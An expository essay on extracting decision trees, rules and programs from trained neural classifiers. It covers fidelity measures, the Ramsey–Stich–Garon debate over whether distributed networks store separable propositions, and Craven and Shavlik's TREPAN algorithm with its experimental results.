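# Can the Knowledge in a Neural Classifier Be Written as an Executable Program?

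## The question, the terms and the measure of agreement

A neural classifier is a computer program that assigns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of measurements, to one of a fixed set of classes. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its decision rule by adjusting a large collection of numbers, called weights, until the classifier's decisions match the labels on a set of examples. Whatever the classifier has learned is stored in the weights. Since the early 1990s, researchers have tried to turn that knowledge into something a person could have written, such as a decision tree, a set of if-then rules, a finite-state machine or a piece of code. This procedure is usually called extraction, and the trained network it starts from is called the source network.

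Whether extraction succeeds depends on the test. We could test whether the program reproduces the network's decisions, follows the same steps as the network, is short enough for a person to check, or does useful work after the network is removed. A program can pass any one of these tests and fail the others.

### What a neural classifier computes

A network is made of units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The result is the unit's activation on that input. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. They are usually arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as its inputs. The last layer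 produces one output score per class, often called a logit, and the class with the highest score is the network's decision. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest.

Suppose three sensors each report 0 or 1, and a network uses them to choose between "alarm" and "no alarm". It has one hidden unit, with a weight of 1 on every sensor and a bias of −1, so the unit's activation is h = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1). The score for "alarm" is h, and the score for "no alarm" is fixed at 0.5. With at most one sensor on, h is 0 and "no alarm" wins by a margin of 0.5. With two on, h is 1 and "alarm" wins by 0.5. With all three on, h is 2 and "alarm" wins by 1.5. The network therefore raises the alarm when at least two of the three sensors are on, although that rule is not written explicitly anywhere in it.

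Most networks that process text are now transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and gives each token a vector (a list of numbers). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes the rest of the network as components that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. Each layer has two parts. The first, attention, moves information between token positions. For each position, it computes how much weight to give every position and combines their contents accordingly. The second, a block of ordinary hidden units, then transforms each position separately. Both parts add their output to the stream, so the stream at any layer equals the original token vectors plus everything the components have written up to that point. A text classifier computes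 its class scores from the final state of the stream.

The single hidden unit of the alarm network has one function. Barez and colleagues report that individual units in large trained networks often respond strongly to several concepts that seem unrelated to human observers, and that changing such a unit's activation affects behaviour connected with each concept. A single concept may also correspond to a pattern across many units. In 1986, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues described this arrangement as distributed representation, in which many units or weights jointly carry a piece of information and each also serves other information. This is the main reason to doubt that extraction is possible, because no weight then corresponds to a rule. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that distributed knowledge has no separable parts.

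### Explicit, executable, inspectable

A source network is already executable, because a computer can calculate a decision from the weights and an input by definite steps. But the network is not explicit. An explicit representation has a separate part for each condition on which a decision depends, and a reader can point to, change or delete that part. Decision trees have this property. Each internal node of a standard tree holds a test such as "is feature j above threshold b?", and a prediction is a path of such tests from the root to a leaf that carries a class label (Li, Song and colleagues, 2022). According to *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026), trees and linear models count as transparent because their structure lets every component be interpreted directly.

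Knowledge is also often explicit without being executable. "The network mostly relies on pairs of sensors" is explicit, but nobody can run it, and two readers may derive different predictions from it. An executable representation prevents this because it returns a decision for every input, and anyone can compare that decision with the network's.

Whether a person can inspect a program depends on its size and vocabulary. A decision tree with a million leaves is explicit and executable, but no one can work through it. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) adopts three criteria from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton: a person can reasonably work through each step of the calculation, each parameter makes sense by itself, and the model belongs to a class whose theoretical behaviour is known. As a program grows, it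 fails the first criterion before the others. Similarly, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatise on the theory of deep learning, notes that a subnetwork isolated as an explanation can track the network's computation correctly and still be too large to understand. Even a short program can be hard to inspect if its terms are unfamiliar. A reader learns little from the rule "if unit 212 exceeds 0.7, answer yes" until somebody has established what unit 212 responds to.

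### Three routes from network to program

One approach is to learn from the network's answers. The researcher feeds inputs to the source network, records its decisions, and fits a tree or a rule set using those decisions as labels. For the alarm network, eight queries cover every possible input, and the two-of-three rule can be read off the resulting table. With thirty binary inputs, the table would have more than a billion rows, so the choice of queries matters. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced the standard early example, TREPAN, an algorithm that grows a decision tree by querying a trained network. Because this approach uses only inputs and decisions, it works for any classifier but gives no evidence about what happens inside it.

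Another method is to translate the weights into a program. The alarm network outputs "alarm" when h exceeds 0.5, which happens when the sensor readings add up to more than 1.5, that is, when at least two of them are 1. Each step is algebra, so we know without a test set that the program agrees with the network on every input. But the program can become large. Each ReLU unit either outputs zero or passes its sum through, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations of these two states, and a complete translation has to cover every combination that some input can produce.

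Researchers can also fit rules to activations. They run the network on many inputs, record the activations of the hidden units, and look for a rule that connects these values with the network's decisions. In the alarm network, the rule is "alarm if h is above 0.5". In a large network this requires a readout, a procedure that turns raw activations into a manageable number of named or numbered signals. The rules can then be short, but their inputs are internal values of the network, so the network must keep running unless somebody writes a program that computes the signals from the original input.

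The older literature sorts these methods slightly differently. Li and colleagues list "pedagogical" techniques, which treat the network as a black box, "decompositional" techniques, which work from its internal connections, and "eclectic" techniques, which mix the two. Fitting rules to activations comes closest to the eclectic group, since it looks inside the network without examining most of the weights.

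### What "faithful" can mean

Researchers commonly call an extracted program "faithful" to its source, but the word can refer to at least three different claims. The alarm example shows that one of these claims can hold without another. A second network for the same task has a different structure, with one hidden unit for each pair of sensors: ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1), ReLU(x₁ + x₃ − 1) and ReLU(x₂ + x₃ − 1). The score for "alarm" is the sum of the three activations, and the score for "no alarm" is again 0.5. All three units stay at zero when at most one sensor is on. Exactly one unit reaches 1 when two sensors are on, and all three do when three are on. This pairwise network therefore makes the same decision as the original counting network on all eight inputs.

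Suppose a program adds up the sensor readings and raises the alarm if the total is at least 2. The program is perfectly faithful to both networks if "faithful" means "makes the same decisions". If it means "performs the same computation", the program describes the counting network well, because that network's hidden unit tracks the total, but describes the pairwise network poorly, because none of its hidden units tracks the total.

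The remaining claim concerns new kinds of input. Suppose a model that reports fractions replaces the sensors, and all three readings are 0.55. In the counting network, h is 0.65 and the alarm goes off. In the pairwise network, each unit is at 0.10, the sum is 0.30, and the alarm stays silent. The program's total is 1.65, below its threshold of 2, so its alarm stays silent too. The program therefore disagrees with the counting network, whose intermediate step it shares, and agrees with the pairwise network, whose steps are different. The original data could not have shown this, because thresholds of 1.5 and 2 give the same results when every reading is 0 or 1.

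Gauderis and colleagues call the first two claims behavioural faithfulness, which requires equal outputs, and explanatory faithfulness, which requires intermediate steps that closely match the network's activations layer by layer. They define explanatory faithfulness relative to a distribution of data, which leaves open what happens outside that distribution. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, illustrate the gap between decisions and computation with two sorting algorithms, Quicksort and Mergesort, which always return the same list but get there in different ways. Equal output is therefore necessary but not sufficient for equal strategy. A low rate of agreement can refute the claim that a program follows the network's computation, but a high rate cannot establish it. To establish it, researchers need interventions, which are deliberate changes to the network's internal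 state.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a study of the explanations that language models give for their own answers, makes a more modest version of the claim about new inputs. It counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. This is a much weaker requirement than handling sensors of a new type, or strings ten times longer than any in the training data, and a method that meets it may still fail on those.

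Faithfulness in any of these senses is different from being convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) made this distinction standard in research on language processing. An explanation is plausible to the extent that it convinces people, and faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg consider plausible but unfaithful explanations especially dangerous. In their example, a judge receives a prediction of reoffending with a persuasive explanation unrelated to the model's reasoning. They also construct an absurd system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions because they could recognize errors from the odd highlighting, but they would learn nothing from it about how the model works.

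Two of their guidelines apply directly to extraction. A test of faithfulness should not use people's opinions of the explanation, and it should not use the correct labels either, because a faithful explanation must also account for the model's mistakes. If a medical classifier has learned to rely on the scanner's serial number, the faithful tree is the one that begins with that number, even though a doctor would find a tree that begins with blood pressure and age more sensible.

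Jacovi and Goldberg trace the use of agreement in decisions as evidence of faithfulness to the assumption that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They report this assumption without endorsing it, and the two sorting algorithms are a counterexample. They also argue that an explanation is an approximation, so it loses information and must deviate from the model on some inputs. They conclude that researchers should measure degrees of faithfulness instead of asking for a yes or no. An exact translation of the weights is not an approximation, so this argument does not apply to it, but the advice is sound for the other two routes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts the graded view and adds that a check of faithfulness must be able to refute the explanation.

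### Fidelity and gold accuracy

Agreement in decisions is the easiest of the three claims to measure. Write f for the source network, g for the extracted program, and D for a distribution of inputs. The fidelity of g to f is

Pr[g(x) = f(x)], with x drawn from D.

In practice researchers estimate fidelity as the share of test cases on which the program and the network make the same decision. Fidelity is defined relative to a distribution of cases, so a program may have a fidelity of 99% on the patients of one hospital and 80% on those of another. The measure also ignores margins, so a case that the network decides by a narrow margin counts as much as one that it decides by a wide margin.

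Gold accuracy is the probability that a system's decision matches the dataset's label y, which is Pr[f(x) = y] for the network and Pr[g(x) = y] for the program. The two accuracies constrain fidelity only loosely. For example, suppose that on 1,000 cases with two classes, the network errs on 100 and the program on 120, and that both err on k of these cases. When both err, they make the same decision, because there is only one wrong class. They therefore disagree on the cases where exactly one of them errs, and there are (100 − k) + (120 − k) = 220 − 2k of these. If no errors coincide, they disagree on 220 cases and fidelity is 78%. If the program errs on every case the network gets wrong, they disagree on 20 and fidelity is 98%.

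| Errors in common (k) | Disagreements | Fidelity | Agreement on the network's 100 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 220 | 78% | 0% |
| 12 | 196 | 80.4% | 12% |
| 50 | 120 | 88% | 50% |
| 100 | 20 | 98% | 100% |

The row with 12 common errors is what we would expect if the two systems' errors were statistically independent (0.10 × 0.12 × 1,000 = 12). A program written without consulting this network would agree with it about 80% of the time, just because both are usually right.

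Fidelity and gold accuracy can move in opposite directions. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (2021), Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" network. When student and teacher shared a small architecture and the task was to recognise handwritten digits, the students reached over 99% agreement on test data, given enough examples. With a larger architecture and a harder set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement was far lower, although the student again shared the teacher's architecture and could in principle have matched it exactly. As the researchers added examples, the students agreed with the teacher more but became less accurate, and those trained on the fewest examples were more accurate than the teacher. When the teacher was a group of three networks, agreement and accuracy rose together. In language models, *On the Generalization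 vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) also found only a weak correlation between a student's agreement with its teacher and its performance. An extracted program's accuracy is therefore poor evidence of its fidelity to the network, and vice versa.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that accuracy compares a model's predictions with outcomes in the world, while faithfulness compares an explanation with the model. Even high scores on both would not show that the model reaches its predictions in the way the world produces the outcomes. For example, a rule extracted from a network that predicts disease describes the network, and treating it as a claim about the disease requires independent medical evidence.

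### Baselines and errors in common

Judging a fidelity figure requires a baseline. The simplest is a program that ignores its input and always returns the network's most frequent decision. If the network answers "no" in 950 of 1,000 cases, this program has a fidelity of 95%. A tree with 96% fidelity disagrees with the network in 40 cases, only 10 fewer than the baseline, so it is a much smaller improvement than the percentage suggests. The baseline's fidelity depends on how often the network returns each class, which may differ from how often each label occurs in the data.

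Wood-Doughty and colleagues used a more demanding comparison. Their source network assigned diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital discharge summaries from a set of 8,922. For each code, they trained a linear model on word counts to imitate the network's output. For comparison, they trained linear models of equal complexity on the true codes. Each summary has only a few codes, so a model that assigned none would agree with the network on almost every decision. They therefore chose measures that give no credit for such agreement. One was the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. With the network's decisions as the target, the average AUC over codes was 0.980 for the imitating models and 0.734 for the comparison models. Another was the F1 score, which combines the share of assigned codes that are right with the share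 of right codes that the model finds. Pooled over all decisions, it was 0.416 for the imitating models and 0.353 for the comparison models.

They conclude that the imitation is "quite faithful". This holds for the ranking of cases, but the F1 of 0.416 for yes-or-no decisions is weak, and only a little better than that of the comparison models, which had no access to the network. This may be partly because the imitators' raw outputs are not proper probabilities and so suit a fixed cut-off badly. Scored against the true codes, the imitators had a pooled F1 of 0.326, the comparison models 0.278 and the network itself 0.536. But the comparison models had higher precision on the eight top-ranked codes, 0.547 to the imitators' 0.483, so whether the imitators predict the true codes better depends on the measure.

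Agreement on the network's errors is a harder test than agreement on the test set as a whole. Any competent program will agree with the network on the cases it gets right, whether or not the program has captured anything particular to the network, but a program that is good at the task will tend to disagree with the network's errors. Suppose an extraction procedure returned the true rule behind the labels. In the example of the 1,000 cases, that rule would have 90% fidelity, yet it would match the network on none of its 100 errors.

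Geirhos and colleagues developed this idea into a measure called error consistency to compare image classifiers with people. They take the observed share of cases on which both systems are right or both are wrong, subtract the share expected if their errors were independent, and divide by the largest possible improvement over chance: κ = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). In the example, the expected share is 0.804, so fidelities of 88% and 98% correspond to κ values of about 0.39 and 0.90. With more than two classes, κ is no longer a rescaled fidelity, because two systems can both be wrong and still give different answers. When Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to altered images, networks agreed with one another more than people did, and consistency between networks and people was close to zero in two of three experiments.

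*Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) describes several weaknesses of the measure. κ is undefined if both systems are perfect, and zero if exactly one is, regardless of the other's errors. It cannot be high when the two systems differ greatly in accuracy. Estimates of κ are also noisy, and even with 400 cases the 95% confidence interval spans about 0.2. These weaknesses matter for extraction because a good source network may leave only a few dozen errors to examine.

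As a control, Stanton and colleagues propose training another network independently on the same task, running the same procedure on it, and measuring how well the resulting student agrees with the original teacher. If it agrees about as well as the student made from that teacher, the agreement comes from general competence at the task, and the procedure has transferred nothing specific to that teacher. The same control would work equally well for extracted programs.

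### What a test without disagreements shows

If the program and the network agree on every test case, this limits how low the fidelity can be but does not prove that it is 100%. Let p be the true rate of disagreement on the distribution D. The probability that n independent cases from D show no disagreement is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper confidence bound on p, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For large n the bound is very nearly −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 2.996/n, which statisticians round to 3/n and call the rule of three. The bound is about 0.3% after a thousand cases without a disagreement and about 3% after a hundred. If the network errs on 100 of the thousand cases, the bound on disagreement among its errors is about 3%, because only those 100 cases count.

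The rule assumes that the cases are independent draws from D and that the program was final before anyone looked at them. Near-duplicates in the test set violate the first assumption, and choosing the best of fifty candidate programs by their score on the same cases violates the second. The bound also applies only to inputs drawn from D, at the frequencies they have in D. A test with 1,000 cases has about a 90% chance of missing a disagreement that occurs on one input in 10,000. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats this as a serious problem for safety work, because an explanation of average behaviour may miss a pathway that becomes active only under adversarial or unusual prompts.

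## A sixteen-proposition network and the case against separable knowledge

A fidelity score compares decisions, so it does not show whether a network's knowledge has separate parts that a program could list. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, the philosophers Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argued that in some networks it does not. Connectionists, the cognitive scientists who model the mind with neural networks, had begun to offer such networks as theories of how human memory stores knowledge. Ramsey and colleagues asked what would follow for beliefs if those theories were right, and built an example small enough to check by hand.

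### Two small networks

Their Network A takes a coded sentence such as "Dogs have fur" and classifies it as true or false. The code is sixteen binary digits, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, and each digit sets one input unit. The input units feed four hidden units, which feed a single output unit. Training adjusts one weight per connection and one bias for each hidden and output unit, 73 numbers in total.

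Ramsey and colleagues trained the network by backpropagation, an algorithm that calculates how much each weight contributed to an error and adjusts the weight slightly to reduce the error. They stopped when the output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. The table gives the sixteen training sentences with their codes. Brackets mark the network's answers to two sentences outside the training set, and a dash marks a sentence for which the paper gives no answer.

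| | fur 00001111 | paws 00110011 | fleas 00111111 | legs 00111100 | scales 00110000 | fins 00001100 | gills 00000011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs 11000011 | true | true | true | true | false | false | – |
| Cats 11001100 | true | true | true | (true) | (false) | false | false |
| Fish 11110000 | – | – | false | false | true | true | true |

The task needs hidden units because, without them, the output would depend on one weighted sum of the sixteen digits. "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" are true, while "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs" are false. Together, the two true sentences contain the same digits as the two false ones, so their weighted sums add up to the same total. No weights could therefore put both true sentences above a threshold and both false ones below it. The hidden units have to respond to combinations of animal and attribute. For "Dogs have fur",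 the four hidden units have activations of 21, 75, 73 and 12, presumably on a scale of 0 to 100.

Ramsey and colleagues then trained Network B in the same way on the same sixteen sentences plus one more, "Fish have eggs", with the code 11110000 11001000. They found "many and widespread" differences between the two trained networks' weights and biases, and could not identify any part of Network B as the new sentence.

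### The argument against separable parts

They contrast this with the semantic network, an older kind of model that stores each proposition as its own labelled node with links to the concepts involved. A modeller can delete one proposition's node without changing the rest, and can check whether a given search ever reached it. Ramsey and colleagues think that people ordinarily treat beliefs in the same way. In their example, Inspector Clouseau hears the butler claim that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service. Either belief could lead him to conclude that the butler is lying, and people ordinarily assume that there is a fact about which one did. Ramsey and colleagues call this common-sense view propositional modularity, which holds that beliefs are "functionally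 discrete, semantically interpretable, states that play a causal role" in thought and behaviour.

1. Common sense treats beliefs as separate items, each with its own content, and each able to be active in one episode of thought and idle in another.
2. In a network like Network A, no unit, weight or bias stands for one proposition, and each of them contributes to many.
3. It therefore makes no sense to ask whether the stored proposition "Dogs have fur" caused a particular answer.
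4. So if networks of this kind are the best account of human memory, nothing in the mind matches the common-sense notion of a belief, and beliefs do not exist.

The conclusion is conditional, and Ramsey and colleagues do not claim that human memory works like Network A. They also limit the conclusion to networks whose hidden units have no natural interpretation and whose builders present them as psychological theories, not as accounts of how the brain implements some other theory.

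They also argue that psychologists can state scientific laws about everyone who believes that dogs have fur, because common sense treats these people as one kind. But the networks that store "Dogs have fur", they say, have nothing in common that connectionist theory could describe, and form only a "chaotically disjunctive set".

The claim about the network's parts is the one that matters for extraction, and the comparison between Networks A and B is weaker evidence for that claim than it seems. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks trained on identical data can end up with different weights throughout. Ramsey and colleagues report no such pair, so we cannot tell how much of the difference between A and B is due to "Fish have eggs". Weights can even differ when the computation is the same. Swapping two hidden units of Network A, along with all their connections, changes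 the list of weights but leaves every output the same.

The published codes also contain an exception to the claim that every weight serves many propositions. The ninth and tenth digits are 0 in all sixteen original sentences and 1 in "Fish have eggs", so in Network B the eight weights from those two input units to the hidden units carry a signal only for the new sentence. Setting all eight to zero would leave the other sixteen answers unchanged. If the answer to "Fish have eggs" then fell below the threshold, the network would have lost one proposition and kept the rest, which Ramsey and colleagues think common sense allows and such networks rule out. The codes alone don't show whether it would fall, and the exception is an accident of the coding. These weights are also tied to the attribute "eggs" rather than the whole proposition, since they would affect "Dogs have eggs" too. The weights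 from the other input units do each serve several sentences, so the argument still holds for them. But the example shows that we can sensibly ask where a proposition is stored, if we mean what changes when we alter a part.

### Smolensky's approximation thesis

In *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (1988), the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky had already given a more moderate account of how rules relate to such networks. He distinguishes two levels of description. The conceptual level uses the concepts that people consciously apply to a task, such as "dog" or "fur", while the subconceptual level uses the activities of individual units, which correspond to much finer features. A process that looks like one step at the conceptual level, such as fetching an item from memory, may consist of many small numerical operations at the subconceptual level.

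On this view, the network computes by satisfying soft constraints. Each connection pushes the result one way or the other with a certain strength, and the result is whatever best fits all of them together. At the conceptual level, the system can seem to apply rules that hold without exceptions. Smolensky expects actual behaviour to deviate from these rules because the network doesn't use them to compute. They are an approximation, and the exact description is in terms of units and weights. Ramsey and colleagues report his view that traditional models of the mind relate to connectionist ones roughly as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics.

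The counting network from the alarm example illustrates Smolensky's thesis. The rule "at least two sensors are on" describes the network exactly when every reading is 0 or 1, but not when three sensors each read 0.55. The numerical rule "the sum exceeds 1.5" is exact in both cases, and a computer can run it. The thesis therefore limits what we can say exactly in a familiar vocabulary, but it does not imply that no exact program exists.

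### Replies to the argument

Ramsey and colleagues consider the objection that the propositions might be stored separately in a way that is hard to see. A word processor may scatter the parts of a sentence over many memory addresses, so that nobody inspecting the memory could say where the sentence is, but someone who knew the system could still erase that sentence and leave the others intact. Ramsey and colleagues concede that a network might contain a hidden code of this kind, and that finding one would seriously undermine their argument. But they think the critic must show that such a code is likely, not just possible.

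This case separates two properties that are often both called "distributed". The sentence in the word processor is spread over many places, but each place holds a piece of only one sentence. In Network A, most weights are shared by several propositions, which is called superposition. Daniel Haybron argued in a 2000 paper (abstract on PhilArchive's *Citations of* page for a later chapter by Smolensky) that any difficulty in explaining a network's behaviour by particular stored items comes from superposition and not from distribution. This seems right, because spreading an item out makes it harder to find, whereas sharing weights between items makes it harder to remove one without damaging another.

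In that chapter, "On the projectable predicates of connectionist psychology: A case for belief", Smolensky defended beliefs and found proposition-like structure in the weights of such networks. The arithmetic of training is one reason to expect some such structure. Each time backpropagation processes a sentence, it changes the weights entering a hidden unit by a multiple of that sentence's code. After training with plain backpropagation on the sixteen sentences, the total change is a sum of sixteen terms, one for each proposition, although every weight mixes several of them.

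We cannot recover those sixteen terms from the finished weights, even if we know the starting weights. The codes for "Dogs have legs" and "Fish have scales" add up to the same total as those for "Dogs have scales" and "Fish have legs", so we could increase the contributions of the first two sentences, reduce those of the other two by the same amount, and get identical weights. We could identify each contribution from a record of the training.

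Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel replied with a network of their own. Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes it as a very simple distributed network where one can add or delete a single representation, even though that representation is spread out. Ramsey disputed the example, arguing that no feature of their model is both causally discrete and truly distributed. He was more inclined to agree with them about scientific laws and revised what he had said on that point.

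Egan objects to concluding that a proposition plays no causal role just because no separate part of the network stands for it. That conclusion follows only if a cause has to be a separate, identifiable structure, and Ramsey and colleagues give no argument for this. She compares a proposition to the gene for sickle cell anaemia. Geneticists treat the gene as one thing with one effect, although the chemical structure that realises it may have no special significance in biochemistry. The comparison counts against the claim that beliefs do not exist, but it is less useful for extracting a program, because it allows a proposition to have a causal role without showing how to locate it.

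Stich (1994), in *The Virtues, Challenges and Implications of Connectionism*, a review of the philosopher Andy Clark's book *Associative Engines*, reads Clark as holding that a trained network represents an input by the activations of all its hidden units together. Network A would then represent "Dogs have fur" by the list 21, 75, 73, 12. Stich complains that Clark never explains what makes such a list a representation, or when it would count as a misrepresentation. Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected a similar proposal because a belief lasts for years, while an activation pattern exists only as long as its input is present. This is a good objection if we are looking for beliefs, but it matters much less for extraction, where a temporary state is enough because we want to know what produced the decision on a given input.

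However, patterns across units need independent evidence. Jeffrey Elman and others had sorted the hidden activations of language networks into clusters, which seemed to connect such networks with symbolic categories. *The Worrying Statistics of Connectionist Representation* (Thornton, 1994) later reconsidered what those clusters imply. One worry is that activations may fall into groups just because the inputs do, whether or not the network's later steps use the grouping.

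Clark also proposed a way to identify causes without finding separate parts. Under his test, a belief caused an action if the person would not have acted without it. Stich objects in *Do True Believers Exist?*, using the Clouseau example again. Suppose Clouseau's belief about the train led him to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that the hotel was closed and drawn the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. The same problem affects any experiment that removes part of a network. If the decision stays the same, the part may have played no role, or another part may have compensated for its removal.

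### Rules without separate propositions

We can still write a program for Network A's behaviour. The network has sixteen binary inputs, so there are 65,536 possible input strings. We could run them all, call every output above 0.5 "true", and store the results in a table. The table would have perfect fidelity however the weights were arranged. For networks with too many possible inputs to list, exact conversion can translate the weights into an equivalent program.

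A much shorter program fits every answer in the published evidence. It returns "true" when either the third digit is 1 or at least four of the last eight digits are 1, but not both. Only the code for fish has a 1 in the third place, and only the codes for fur, paws, fleas and legs have four or more 1s. This rule reproduces the sixteen training labels, Network A's answers on "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", and the label of "Fish have eggs". Because the rule was chosen to fit these cases, its agreement with them does not show that it is faithful to the network. A test would begin with "Dogs have gills", "Fish have fur" and "Fish have paws", for which the rule gives "false" and the paper reports no answer. Other rules could match the known answers but give different answers on these three.

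A table with one row for each of the sixteen training sentences is also an explicit program that can run, and it gives the same answers as this short rule on all sixteen. We can delete "Dogs have fur" from the table and keep the other fifteen. The short rule has no line for "Dogs have fur", and changing one of its conditions will usually affect several answers. The question of which stored proposition made the short rule return "true" has no answer, just as Ramsey and colleagues maintain for Network A. Knowledge can therefore be written as rules without being divided into propositions, and we could not tell from a network's outputs on those sixteen sentences whether it resembles the table or the short rule.

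High fidelity is therefore no evidence against Ramsey and colleagues. They admit that it would undermine their claim about parts if a researcher altered an internal component and changed the answer to one proposition without changing the others. The researcher would have to do this for many propositions, in a network whose inputs share the same units. Repeated failure would support the claim, but only weakly, since the researcher may have looked for the wrong kind of component. Extraction could also weaken their point about scientific laws. If many networks with different weights all yielded the same program, and interventions confirmed that each network computes that way, the networks would have something in common.

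Smolensky's thesis can be tested differently. It predicts that rules stated in familiar concepts will fit a network well on ordinary inputs but fail on some others, so a short rule of this kind that stayed exact on unusual inputs would count against the thesis for that network. An exact program made of thresholds on weighted sums would not, because it belongs to the lower level, where Smolensky expects exactness. Extracting programs from artificial classifiers cannot settle whether people have beliefs. That depends on how human memory works and on what common sense assumes about belief, and Stich himself came to think that philosophers would need serious empirical work to establish what common sense assumes.

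## Decision trees and code learned by questioning a network

Ramsey and colleagues' Network A has only 65,536 possible inputs, so a researcher could list its output for every one. A network that reads 57 positions of DNA, each with four possible nucleotides, has 4⁵⁷ possible inputs, or about 2 × 10³⁴. To learn its rule from its outputs, a researcher has to test a tiny share of the inputs and generalise to the rest. Craven and Shavlik designed their tree-growing algorithm, TREPAN, for this situation.

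### How TREPAN grows a tree

Programs such as C4.5, a widely used tree learner of the 1990s, start from a fixed set of labelled examples. They find the test that best separates the classes, use it to split the examples into two branches, and repeat the search on each branch. Each split leaves fewer examples per branch, so the tests near the bottom of the tree may depend on only a handful.

TREPAN follows the same basic procedure with different data. It first replaces the label on each training example with the network's decision. If a patient has heart disease and the network outputs "no", the tree learns "no". TREPAN then generates more inputs and has the network classify those too. In Craven and Shavlik's experiments, it used at least 1,000 cases to choose each test, so if 40 training examples reached a node, it generated another 960. Each of these had to satisfy the tests on the path from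 the root to that node. Within that limit, TREPAN draws each feature's value at random, with the frequencies found in the training data. If 30% of the patients smoke, so do about 30% of the generated patients.

A node can combine several conditions in an m-of-n test, which succeeds when at least m of its n conditions hold. Craven and Shavlik give the example 2-of-{a, not b, c}. If all three features are true, a and c hold and the test succeeds. If a and b are true and c is false, only a holds and the test fails. The alarm network from earlier fits into a single node, 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃}. A tree that can test only one sensor at a time needs five internal nodes for the same rule. It tests the first sensor, then the second on both branches, then the third wherever the first two disagree.

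There are too many possible m-of-n tests to try them all, so TREPAN begins with the best single condition and adds others one at a time, either keeping m the same or raising it by one. In his doctoral thesis, *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) scores the candidates by information gain, which is how much a test reduces uncertainty about the network's decision. (The original version of TREPAN used a closely related measure.) Suppose the eight inputs to the alarm network are equally common. Half of them raise the alarm, so the uncertainty starts at 1 bit. Testing x₁ alone removes 0.19 bits, and 2-of-{x₁, x₂} removes 0.31. Adding x₃ without raising m gives 2-of-{x₁, x₂, x₃}, which removes the whole bit and ends the search.

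Most tree learners finish one branch before turning to the next. TREPAN instead expands the node with the highest value of

reach × (1 − fidelity),

where reach is the estimated share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the tree's current rate of agreement with the network on those inputs. Suppose 60% of inputs reach one node and the tree agrees with the network on 95% of them. The product is 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.03. Another node receives only 10% of inputs, but the tree agrees on just 60% of them, which gives 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04. TREPAN expands the smaller node first. The product is the share of all inputs that reach the node and get a different answer from the network, so it is also the most that expanding the node could add to the tree's overall fidelity.

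TREPAN makes a node a leaf when the network's answers show, at a chosen confidence level, that nearly all the inputs reaching it belong to one class. Craven derives that this takes z²(1 − ε)/ε unanimous answers, where ε is the tolerated share of exceptions and z depends on the confidence level. For 5% exceptions and 95% confidence, z is 1.645 and the formula gives 52 answers. An exact calculation gives 59, because the formula relies on an approximation. TREPAN also stops when the tree reaches a size set by the user, which was 15 internal nodes in the first experiments. This limit keeps the tree readable but may reduce its fidelity.

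### What the trees copied

Craven and Shavlik tested TREPAN on four two-class tasks: diagnosing heart disease (303 patients); recognising promoters, the stretches of DNA where the reading of a gene begins (468 sequences); recognising DNA that codes for proteins (20,000 sequences); and predicting the party of members of the US Congress from their votes (435 members). They compared TREPAN with C4.5 and with ID2-of-3, which also uses m-of-n tests. Both learned from the dataset's labels without using the network. All the scores come from test cases that the networks and trees had not seen.

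| | Heart disease | Promoters | Protein coding | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold accuracy, network | 84.5% | 90.6% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
| Gold accuracy, C4.5 | 71.0% | 84.4% | 90.3% | 89.2% |
| Gold accuracy, ID2-of-3 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| Gold accuracy, TREPAN | 81.8% | 87.6% | 91.4% | 90.8% |
| Fidelity, TREPAN | 94.1% | 85.7% | 92.4% | 95.9% |
| Agreement on the network's errors, TREPAN (calculated) | 90% | 40% | 58% | 83% |
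| Internal nodes, C4.5 | 17.5 | 11.2 | 155.0 | 20.1 |
| Internal nodes, TREPAN | 11.8 | 9.2 | 10.0 | 11.2 |

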